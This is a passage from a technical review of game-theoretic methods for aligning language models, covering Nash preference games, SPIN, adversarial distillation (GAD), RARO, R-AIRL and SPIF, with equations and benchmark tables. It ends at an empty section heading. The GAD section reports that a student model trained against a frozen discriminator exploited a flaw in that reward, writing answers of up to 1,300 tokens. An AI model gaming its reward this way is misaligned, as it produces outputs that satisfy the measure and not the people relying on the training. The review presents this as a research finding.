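The first line predicts the next policy using the previous round's win rates, and the second makes the actual update using the win rates against that predicted policy.

The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the policy may look close to equilibrium among the responses it currently produces while giving too little probability to another response needed for equilibrium. That response's probability grows exponentially but may start near zero. With $\eta=0.5$, a response that starts at probability $10^{-100}$ and wins 60% of its comparisons takes about 4,600 rounds to become common. The second phase begins once the policy is close enough to equilibrium, and the divergence then shrinks by a constant factor per round.

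The proven rate is proportional to $p_{\min}^3$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the limiting equilibrium gives to any response. With ten equally likely responses, this factor is 0.001. An earlier proof by Wei and colleagues (2020) also required the equilibrium to be unique, and its factor for the same example is $10^{-30}$. The new bound on the length of the first phase contains $N^2/p_{\min}^6$, where $N$ is the number of responses. Since $p_{\min}$ is at most $1/N$, this term grows at least as fast as $N^8$.

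The main assumption is that some equilibrium uses every possible response. This holds in rock, paper, scissors but is implausible for language, where the equilibrium would have to include every string of nonsense. It also fails whenever one response beats all others. Dudík and colleagues' sampled preference matrices for search rankers suggest that equilibria usually use few options. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Yang Cai and colleagues that the last iterate of this method can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions per player.

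The experiments used artificial games with 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for neural ones. In the tabular games, optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly every time, while the penalized methods stopped at a gap that depended on the strength of the penalty. The optimistic method also performed best with neural policies. SPPO, Magnetic Preference Optimization and ONPO did not converge, possibly because the researchers allowed only ten gradient steps for each inner optimization problem. They lacked the resources to test the optimistic method on a language model.

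### Learning the preferences from data

All of these rates assume that the learner can compute exact win rates. In practice, it must estimate them from comparisons, and the data may contain little information about the responses that matter. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, ask how many comparisons are enough for the KL-penalized game. They assume that the true preference function belongs to a known finite class $\mathcal G$ and that a solver can compute the equilibrium for any function in the class.

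With a fixed dataset, the learner keeps every preference function in $\mathcal G$ that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result over both the opponent and the remaining functions. This pessimism discourages the policy from relying on win rates that the data do not support. After $n$ comparisons, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no opponent's advantage exceeds

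$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\ln(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how large the error in judging the equilibrium policy against the worst-case opponent can be, relative to the error on the recorded pairs. With a million candidate functions and 95% confidence, keeping the advantage to at most 0.1 requires about $54{,}000\,C$ comparisons.

For language models, $C$ is probably enormous. Ye and colleagues cite training runs in which the trained policy assigned its responses, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (72 billion) times the probability that the starting model did. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma chat models of different sizes. A fixed dataset from one model is therefore unlikely to cover the equilibrium policy and all its possible opponents.

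Their online algorithm collects new comparisons in batches, each comparing responses from two players. The main player computes the equilibrium for the preference function that best fits the data so far. The other, the enhancer, looks for the policy whose comparisons with the main player are most uncertain. If the class $\mathcal G$ is not too complex, only a limited number of batches can be very surprising, so at least one of the main player's policies must be near equilibrium.

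Finding the most uncertain policy is impractical for a language model, so the experiments used the best of four responses from the main player instead. Three rounds of this procedure raised a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 4.6% to 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO. Like other comparisons between online and offline training, this test does not show how much the game contributed. It also does not test the theoretical exploration rule, because best-of-four selection picks responses for their quality rather than for the uncertainty of the comparison.

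### When ordinary sampling misses the best response

Nan and colleagues proved that INPO with ordinary sampling can need exponentially many preference pairs when the KL penalty weight $\tau$ is small. In their worst-case game, if INPO collects fewer than about $\delta e^{1/(4\tau)}/4$ pairs in total, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy it has produced is still far from equilibrium. For $\tau=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, the threshold is about 1.8 billion pairs. For $\tau=0.1$ and the same $\delta$, it is less than one pair, so the result places no meaningful limit on INPO.

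Their algorithm ENPO separates improvement from exploration. It improves the policy by fitting the mirror descent step to the collected comparisons, with an extra term that keeps the update small by raising the probability of the policy's own recent responses. It explores with a sampling policy under which the new policy could still differ most from some alternative the data have not ruled out. Unlike Ye and colleagues' algorithm, it needs neither an equilibrium solver nor a separate preference model. Its regret grows like $\sqrt T$ without the exponential factor, but round $t$ requires on the order of $t^3$ comparisons. With the batch sizes in the theorem, 100 rounds take about 26 million comparisons.

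For language models, the researchers used a variant called DENPO, which replaces the search for a sampling policy with an approximation that needs less compute. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with several step sizes and repeated each run three times. The table shows average length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and win rates on Arena-Hard. The starting model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard.

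| Step size relative to INPO's default | AlpacaEval, INPO | AlpacaEval, DENPO | Arena-Hard, INPO | Arena-Hard, DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 2 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

DENPO has no advantage over INPO at the default step size. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by two points on AlpacaEval and four on Arena-Hard, and it still works at large step sizes that ruin INPO. Either exploration or the term that keeps updates small could explain this pattern. The training labels also came from a reward model, so preferences in this experiment could not form a cycle.

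### Solving the game at inference time

The problem of the last iterate does not arise if the game is small enough to solve for each prompt. Best-of-Nash, a method from *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026), leaves the language model unchanged and samples $N$ responses. A preference model compares every pair, a linear program finds an equilibrium of the resulting $N$-by-$N$ game, and the system draws its answer from that equilibrium. If one response beats all the others, the method returns it, and if the best ones form a cycle, it randomizes among them.

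A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic updates and returns the average of the iterates. Averaging a language model's weights is impractical, but here each iterate is only a list of $N$ probabilities. With 64 responses, either method requires 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

The guarantee depends on the preference model's root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on pairs of sampled responses and on a coverage number $C_{\text{uni}}$, which is one divided by the probability of the language model's rarest possible response. With $N\ge4C_{\text{uni}}\ln(2/\varepsilon)$ samples, the duality gap of Best-of-Nash in the true preference game is at most $3\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$. For five equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, 106 samples guarantee a gap of at most 0.15. For free-form text, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is so large that the bound is vacuous.

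This bound is also provably the best possible in the worst case, up to a constant factor, because a small average error can hide a large error about one rare response, which might beat all the others. For scalar rewards, the best possible bound grows only with the square root of a coverage number, which concerns a single target policy instead of every possible one. Poor coverage therefore worsens the bound more when general preferences are allowed.

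The experiments used 64 responses from an eight-billion-parameter supervised Llama-3 model and 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the chosen responses with the datasets' reference answers. The figures are win rates in percent, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from the model | 62.9 | 44.1 | 23.9 |
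| Best-of-Nash | 73.5 | 68.8 | 48.8 |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1 | 67.8 | 46.7 |

On summaries, both methods performed about as well as the same model trained with DPO. With only 100 prompts per dataset, the differences between the two methods are well within sampling error. Hosseini and colleagues note that neither method can find a good response if the model almost never writes one, so such cases still require fine-tuning.

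### Games over whole conversations

The methods so far compare single responses, which can reward the wrong behavior in a conversation. A tutor who gives away the answer may win when only the next reply is compared but lose when whole lessons are compared. Shani and colleagues (2024) therefore developed MTPO, a self-play method for preferences between whole conversations. It uses mirror descent over the turns and, according to Tiapkin and colleagues, has been proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

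A Hedge learner can act at every point in the conversation, as in SPO's theoretical algorithm. The value of a reply is the probability that, if the current policy continues from there, the complete conversation will beat one from the opponent. Yongtao Wu and colleagues (2025) also formulate multi-turn alignment as a two-player Markov game and solve it with an optimistic update. In both formulations, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of turns, so a practical version has to estimate the values with a network.

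## Games on demonstrations for language models (2017–2026)

A preference game needs a judge to compare the policy's responses. A developer who has only reference answers can instead train a discriminator to tell those answers from the policy's own and derive the reward from its output, as in GAIL. Researchers tried this on text around 2017, largely abandoned it, and returned to it in 2024 with much stronger language models.

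### Adversarial text generators

Gradients from a discriminator can pass through an image's pixels to the generator, but they can't pass through text, because tokens are discrete. SeqGAN, which Lantao Yu and colleagues published in 2017, therefore treated the generator as a policy and used the discriminator's score for a finished sentence as the reward. To score an unfinished sentence, it completed the sentence several times and averaged the scores. The generator started from maximum-likelihood training, which is behavioral cloning.

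Researchers applied these games to language models to address exposure bias, their name for the errors that compound when a cloned model continues its own text. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) reports large improvements from SeqGAN on language, poems and music, but adds that other architectures have since overtaken adversarial text generators.

Adversarial methods looked successful early on partly because many evaluations scored the quality of samples and ignored their diversity. A maximum-likelihood model can trade diversity for quality by sampling at a lower temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the model makes safer and more repetitive choices. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) compared the two kinds of model across a range of temperatures and found that maximum likelihood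 gave the better combination of quality and diversity throughout. Exposure bias had evidently done less harm than researchers working on adversarial methods assumed.

Those methods were also slow to train. A transformer can learn from every position of a reference text in parallel, but a generator that trains on its own samples must produce them one token at a time. *InitialGAN* (2022) claims to be the first adversarial text generator to beat maximum likelihood without pretraining, but it lists training speed as an obstacle on large datasets.

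### What a game can add when the text is the state

With a language model, unlike a robot, the state that each action leads to is known exactly, and generation can restart freely from any prefix. Two advantages of interactive imitation are therefore available without a game: learning the environment's dynamics and restarting from the expert's states.

Maximum likelihood also already pursues the discriminator's goal. Suppose a discriminator $f$, with values between −1 and 1, scores the reference answers higher than the policy's by $\delta$ on average. Reweight the policy $\pi$ with a Hedge step, $\pi'(y)\propto\pi(y)e^{\delta f(y)}$. Writing $\pi^*$ for the distribution of reference answers, the standard bound on an average of exponentials gives

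$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi')\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)-\frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

Any discriminator with a lead can therefore be used to raise the likelihood of the reference answers. If $\pi$ already has the highest likelihood in a class that contains these reweighted policies, no such discriminator exists. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) uses this kind of argument to explain why likelihood training dominates in language.

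Any advantage over supervised fine-tuning must therefore have another source. The model may be too small to represent the whole reference distribution, so it matters which parts it fails to capture. A rule for recognizing good answers may be easier to learn from limited data than a policy for writing them (the generation–verification gap). Or the likelihood may take too much computation to evaluate, as when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

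### SPIN: one model as policy and discriminator

In January 2024, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a game that needs only one network. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. In round $k$, the current policy $\pi_k$ answers every prompt in the fine-tuning dataset. A reward function $f$ then learns to score the reference answer $y$ above the policy's answer $y'$, by minimizing

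$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\pi_k}\Big[\ln\big(1+e^{-(f(x,y)-f(x,y'))}\big)\Big].$$

Chen and colleagues chose this logistic loss because simply maximizing the difference in scores would drive the scores to infinity. The next policy maximizes expected $f$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_k$, which gives the mirror descent step $\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_ke^{f/\beta}$.

SPIN merges the two steps by considering only reward functions of the form

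$$f(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}.$$

For such a reward, the mirror descent step returns $\pi$ itself, so a model trained to separate the two sets of answers is already the next policy. Substituting this form into the loss gives the DPO loss, with the reference answer as the winner and the old policy's answer as the loser. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a fine-tuning toolkit, implements SPIN this way. It freezes the DPO reference policy during each round and replaces it with the trained policy when the round ends.

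To see where training stops, take two answers $a$ and $b$. The pair occurs with $a$ as the reference answer in proportion to $\pi^*(a)\pi_k(b)$, and with $b$ as the reference answer in proportion to $\pi^*(b)\pi_k(a)$. The logistic loss is lowest when the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies, so $f=\ln(\pi^*/\pi_k)$ up to a constant. The exact update is then

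$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_k(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\pi_k$ equals $\pi^*$, the ratio is 1 and the policy stays the same. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for $\beta\ge1$, each exact round multiplies $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k)$ by at most $1-1/\beta$.

The condition on $\beta$ matters because too small a value can prevent the policy from converging. Suppose the reference data contain answer A 80% of the time and the policy writes it 50% of the time. With $\beta=1$, one exact round brings the policy to 80%, and with $\beta=2$ it brings the policy to 67%. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy overshoots to 94%, returns to 50% in the next round, and keeps alternating between those two values forever.

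With unlimited data and capacity, supervised fine-tuning would also converge to the data distribution, so SPIN's fixed point cannot explain an improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The fixed-point argument also does not carry over neatly to a dataset with one reference answer per prompt, because a large enough model can perfectly separate those answers from its own and then keep lowering the loss by widening the difference in reward.

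Chen and colleagues ran SPIN on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, using 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The model's average score on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard benchmarks, rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. The leaderboard gains included more than ten percent on the mathematics test GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods. More supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat brought no lasting improvement, while SPIN about matched a model trained by DPO on 62,000 additional preference pairs. ChatGPT wrote UltraChat's conversations, so this experiment is closer to copying a stronger model than to imitating people, although Chen and colleagues call the reference answers human data.

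### Inverse reinforcement learning without sampling

Another route leaves out both the discriminator and the policy's own samples. Let the model's raw output for token $a$ after text $s$ be an action value $Q(s,a)$, and let $V(s)=\ln\sum_ae^{Q(s,a)}$. The usual softmax policy satisfies $\ln\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. If $s'$ is the text after the token, the reward that would make this policy optimal, with a bonus for entropy, is

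$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

Over a complete answer the $V$ terms telescope, leaving only the value of the prompt. In the imitation game, that value is exactly what the learner earns by best-responding to $r$, so subtracting it from the expert's reward leaves $\sum\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. With no restriction on the reward function, the game is therefore plain supervised fine-tuning. A penalty on the squared reward changes it to

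$$\max\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\lambda\sum\big(\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The new term links the values of neighboring prefixes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning treats each next-token prediction separately. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models with this kind of objective in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that its main benefit was keeping outputs diverse while maintaining or improving task performance, even on a fixed dataset. The penalty on the reward, rather than a second network, therefore separates the game from cloning.

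### Distilling a model from its answers alone

Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" whose written answers are all they can see. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning on those answers, which *SODA* (2026) calls the de facto baseline. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a game called generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

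The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score $D(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry loss trains it to score the teacher's answer above the student's, while the student learns to maximize the expected score of its own answers. The two updates alternate throughout training. The discriminator's loss passes the difference in scores through a logistic function, whereas the student's reward is the raw score. The game is therefore not exactly zero-sum, and the regret theorem for zero-sum games applies only loosely.

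The student's update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and uses each response's reward, relative to the group's average, as its advantage.

Ye, Dong and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from real chats and trained five student models for three passes over the data. GPT-4o then wrote its own answer to each test prompt and scored each student's answer against it. The first three columns below use new prompts of the same kind, and the last three use Dolly, an instruction dataset not used in training.

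| Student | Chat: before | Chat: fine-tuned | Chat: GAD | Dolly: before | Dolly: fine-tuned | Dolly: GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 48.8 |

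GAD scores higher than fine-tuning in every row, but the scores fall in a narrow range. The teacher scored only 51.7 on the chat prompts, less than two points above the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any training, so a score near the teacher's does not mean the student is as capable. Human raters also preferred GAD, choosing its answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time in almost all comparisons.

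Fine-tuned students shared more short word sequences with the teacher than GAD students did, yet scored lower. In a toy experiment that may explain why, a student limited to a single bell curve was trained to imitate a teacher distribution with several peaks. Maximum likelihood spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on those the student could reach. This may help small students, which cannot reproduce everything a large teacher writes.

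The best evidence that the game itself helps comes from a control with a frozen discriminator. Ye, Dong and colleagues trained a discriminator on the outputs of a fine-tuned student and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the new student was exploiting a flaw in the reward and producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, unlike anything from the teacher. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

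Both players have to start at a similar level. On Qwen2.5-7B, skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the chat score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning, and skipping the student's warm-up lowered it to 49.7. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies converting the discriminator's scores into advantages as the main remaining difficulty. GRPO usually divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 2.00 and 2.02 produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 3, even if the smaller difference is only noise.

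### RARO: learning to reason without an answer checker

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Essays and poems have no checkable answers, but there are many good examples of them. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples does not teach a model to reason before answering, because they contain only final answers. Computing the likelihood of such an answer is infeasible because it requires summing over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it.

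Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid the sum with a reward $r(a,q)$ that depends only on the question $q$ and the final answer $a$. If the policy is optimal for this reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the gradient of the examples' log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters $\phi$ is

$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r(a,q)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r(a,q)\big]\Big).$$

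This is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with answers in place of paths. Sampling from the policy gives the second term, regardless of the reasoning that came before the answers.

In RARO, the reward comes from a critic that is itself a reasoning model. An early version was given one answer and decided whether an expert or the policy had written it. Once the policy became good, this critic could only guess, so its reward was mostly noise. The final version is given both answers, without being told which is which, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The payoffs on the mathematics task are as follows.

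| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55% sure of another verdict. The two players receive a total reward of 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict, so the game is no longer zero-sum. This reward scheme gives up the equilibrium guarantee but makes the reward steadier when the answers are equally good.

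In RARO, one language model serves as both policy and critic. Half of the critic's comparisons use stored answers from earlier in training, because otherwise the policy could return to flawed answers that the critic no longer detects. Each training step took 15% longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a checker on one task and 32% longer on another, and RARO also needed more steps.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models, not previously trained as reasoning models, on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, with GPT-5's solutions as examples. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, for which the researchers kept only the final answers. In the third task, the model writes a poem to fit a short description. About 40,000 published poems serve as examples, and GPT-5 judges whether the model's poem is better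 than the original. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning | 12.5 | 34.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood of expert answer as reward | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
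| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beats every method that lacks a checker. The iterative DPO baseline is nearly the same as SPIN because its preference pairs always favor the expert's answer over the model's own. Iterative DPO never beats supervised fine-tuning in this table, and on Countdown its accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.2% after the third.

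Much of RARO's lead over supervised fine-tuning comes from letting the model reason for longer. On Countdown, supervised fine-tuning scored 40.7% at every token budget. RARO scored only 33.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning and matched supervised fine-tuning at 512. The RARO model trained with 2,048 tokens reached 61.3% when allowed 4,096.

The results also fit the idea of a generation–verification gap. RARO came within 3.3 points of training with a checker on Countdown, where checking a solution takes a line of arithmetic. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can require solving the whole problem, it fell short by 9.6 points with the smaller model and 8.7 with the larger. The DeepMath critic also has some of the benefits of an answer key, because when the policy's short answer matches the expert's, nothing distinguishes the two. The critic's best verdict is then a tie, which gives the policy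 a reward of 0.6. Poems have no short answer to match, so they are a better test of the method's purpose. RARO still lost three-quarters of the comparisons with published poems, and both players' rewards oscillated during training.

Removing any one component lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath. Removing the store of old answers reduced it from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of supervised fine-tuning. When the critic did not reason, it declared a tie every time, and accuracy was 35.9%. Using single answers instead of pairs gave 36.9%. Removing the tie option gave 38.6% and using separate models gave 39.4%, but with standard errors of 1.9 points, these last two differences may be due to chance.

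After training, using the critic to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

### Keeping the critic from judging style

A critic trained to separate expert text from model text may rely on vocabulary or formatting rather than on whether the reasoning is sound. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) make style alone a poor guide by putting expert and model text in both classes. The positive examples are the expert's reasoning traces and any model traces that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are model traces that reach a different answer and expert traces with inserted errors.

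This helps only where final answers can be compared, so the method, R-AIRL, would be hard to use for poems. On a problem with one correct answer, agreement with the expert's answer is the same test an ordinary checker applies. R-AIRL therefore needs no separate checker, but it gets much of the same information from the demonstrations.

The critic estimates the probability $D(y_t)$ that each token $y_t$ belongs to a positive trace, and the token's reward is $\ln D(y_t)-\ln(1-D(y_t))$. Fanconi and colleagues compared critics that score only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. GRPO then trains the policy on the average reward of each trace and gives all its tokens the same advantage, so the policy does not learn from the finer scores which step to change.

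The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), a broad set of difficult questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical reasoning (MedReason). The figures are the percentages of questions the trained model answered correctly on its first attempt.

| Task and model | Supervised fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
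| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| MedReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

R-AIRL with the best choice of critic beats supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, but its gains outside GSM8K are at most 2.5 points. Scoring only the last token works best in seven cases. Scoring every token can fail badly, because each misjudged token adds noise to the reward. The learned reward is an unreliable measure of progress, since in some runs it kept rising while the policy's accuracy did not. The critic's accuracy is also unreliable, because it falls toward 50% both when the policy matches the expert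 and when the critic has stopped working.

Token scores were more useful for finding errors. The researchers changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward. With scores for every token, that drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The critic had trained on deliberately corrupted traces, so natural mistakes may be harder to locate. Using the reward to pick the best of 16 answers improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The failed Qwen2.5 model in the first row gained the most, 17.4 points, but remained 30 points behind the version trained with last-token rewards.

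### One game behind SPIN, SPPO and INPO

SPIN learns from reference answers, whereas SPPO and INPO learn from win rates against the current policy. Li and colleagues write all three as one imitation game:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;g\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(x,y)]\Big)-\psi(r).$$

Here $g$ is an increasing function, and the regularizer $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward function that determines what the policy minimizes. Suppose $g$ is the identity and $\psi$ only forbids rewards larger than $R$ in absolute value. The best reward is then $R$ wherever the reference distribution assigns more probability than the policy and $-R$ wherever it assigns less, however small the difference. The policy then minimizes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. SPIN's reward, $\ln(\pi^*/\pi_k)$, instead varies with the size of the difference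 but has no upper limit.

Li and colleagues prefer a squared penalty, averaged over both sets of answers:

$$\psi(r)=\frac c2\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r^2]+\mathbb E_{\pi}[r^2]\Big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero for each answer gives the best reward,

$$r(x,y)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. With $c=2$, an answer three times as common in the reference data as in the policy's output earns 0.25, and one that the policy never writes earns 0.5. SPIN would give these answers rewards of 1.1 and infinity. The limit matters most when a reference answer is no better than the policy's own, because SPIN can keep pushing the two apart for no good reason.

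The SPIF algorithm replaces the reward with $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_k)$, as SPIN does. Completing the square turns the game into regression with targets of $1/c$ for reference answers and $-1/c$ for the policy's answers. A further penalty keeps each new reward close to the previous one.

The same algebra covers SPPO. If a response from $\pi_k$ with win rate $w$ against $\pi_k$ counts as expert data with weight $w$ and as learner data with weight $1-w$, the squared penalty leads to SPPO's loss, a regression whose target is proportional to $w-\tfrac12$. INPO follows similarly from pairs of responses, with an extra term for the reference policy.

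| Method | Treated as expert data | Treated as learner data | Penalty on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | reference answers | old policy's answers | none in practice |
| SPIF | reference answers | old policy's answers | squared |
| SPPO | old policy's answers, weighted by win rate | the same answers, weighted by loss rate | squared |
| INPO | pairs of old answers, weighted by the first one's win rate | the same pairs, weighted by the second one's | squared |

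The losses match, but the games differ. In SPIN and SPIF, $\pi^*$ stays fixed and the policy can approach it. In SPPO, the "expert" is a reweighted copy of the current policy and changes every round. If preferences form a cycle, the policy can cycle as it follows these experts, so a proof of convergence to a fixed $\pi^*$ does not show that the policy will reach a minimax winner.

Li and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the imitation game shrinks like $R^2/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds when rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. They take the factor $R^2$ as an argument for small rewards. But shrinking every reward also shrinks the gap, and with the best step size in their proof, the gap as a fraction of $R$ does not depend on $R$. The benefit of having some limit is more convincing than the benefit of having a small one. Their experiments support this, since a limit of 0.5 worked better than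 either 0.125 or 2.

The theorem also assumes that $g$ is the identity, which excludes the usual form of SPIN. It further assumes that the policy class contains the true expert and the reward class contains the true reward. It covers only the average of the policies, while the experiments use the last policy.

For those experiments, the researchers trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat examples and compared SPIF with SPIN and SPACE, a variant of SPIN based on noise-contrastive estimation. In the table below, the first three columns give the average score after three rounds on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The last two give accuracy on GSM8K.

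| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 | 84.9 | 33.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 | 85.7 | 36.9 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 | 86.3 | 39.1 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 | 87.2 | 39.5 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 88.6 | 40.4 |

SPIF consistently beats supervised fine-tuning, but only by 0.7 to 1.8 points on the multiple-choice average and about three points on GSM8K. SPIN does no better than supervised fine-tuning on the multiple-choice tests, much like the SPIN-style baseline in RARO's experiments. SPIN's gradients started at a size of around 10,000 and fell almost to zero, as expected once the logistic loss has separated nearly all the pairs, while SPIF's stayed between about 10 and 100.

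The penalty for changing the reward has a larger effect in SPIF than the theory suggests. With the published settings of $\beta=0.001$ and $c=2$, the regression alone would require the probability of a reference answer to grow by a factor of $e^{500}$. With the penalty at its published strength, the loss is lowest at a factor of about $e$. Removing the penalty nevertheless lowered scores by only 0.04 to 1.9 points on the four benchmarks, so the learning rate and the number of steps probably also limited how far the policy moved.

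SPIF's average score stopped improving after the third of six rounds. Li and colleagues see this as a natural limit, because a method that imitates a fixed set of answers has nothing left to learn once it matches them.

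## Whether the equilibrium is the right target (2025–2026)

The main argument for the equilibrium is that it wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, even when preferences form a cycle. Supporters of a single reward can reply that cycles may be rare or mostly noise, which a reward model averages away. They can also argue that winning most comparisons is different from serving people well on average.

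### How common cycles are

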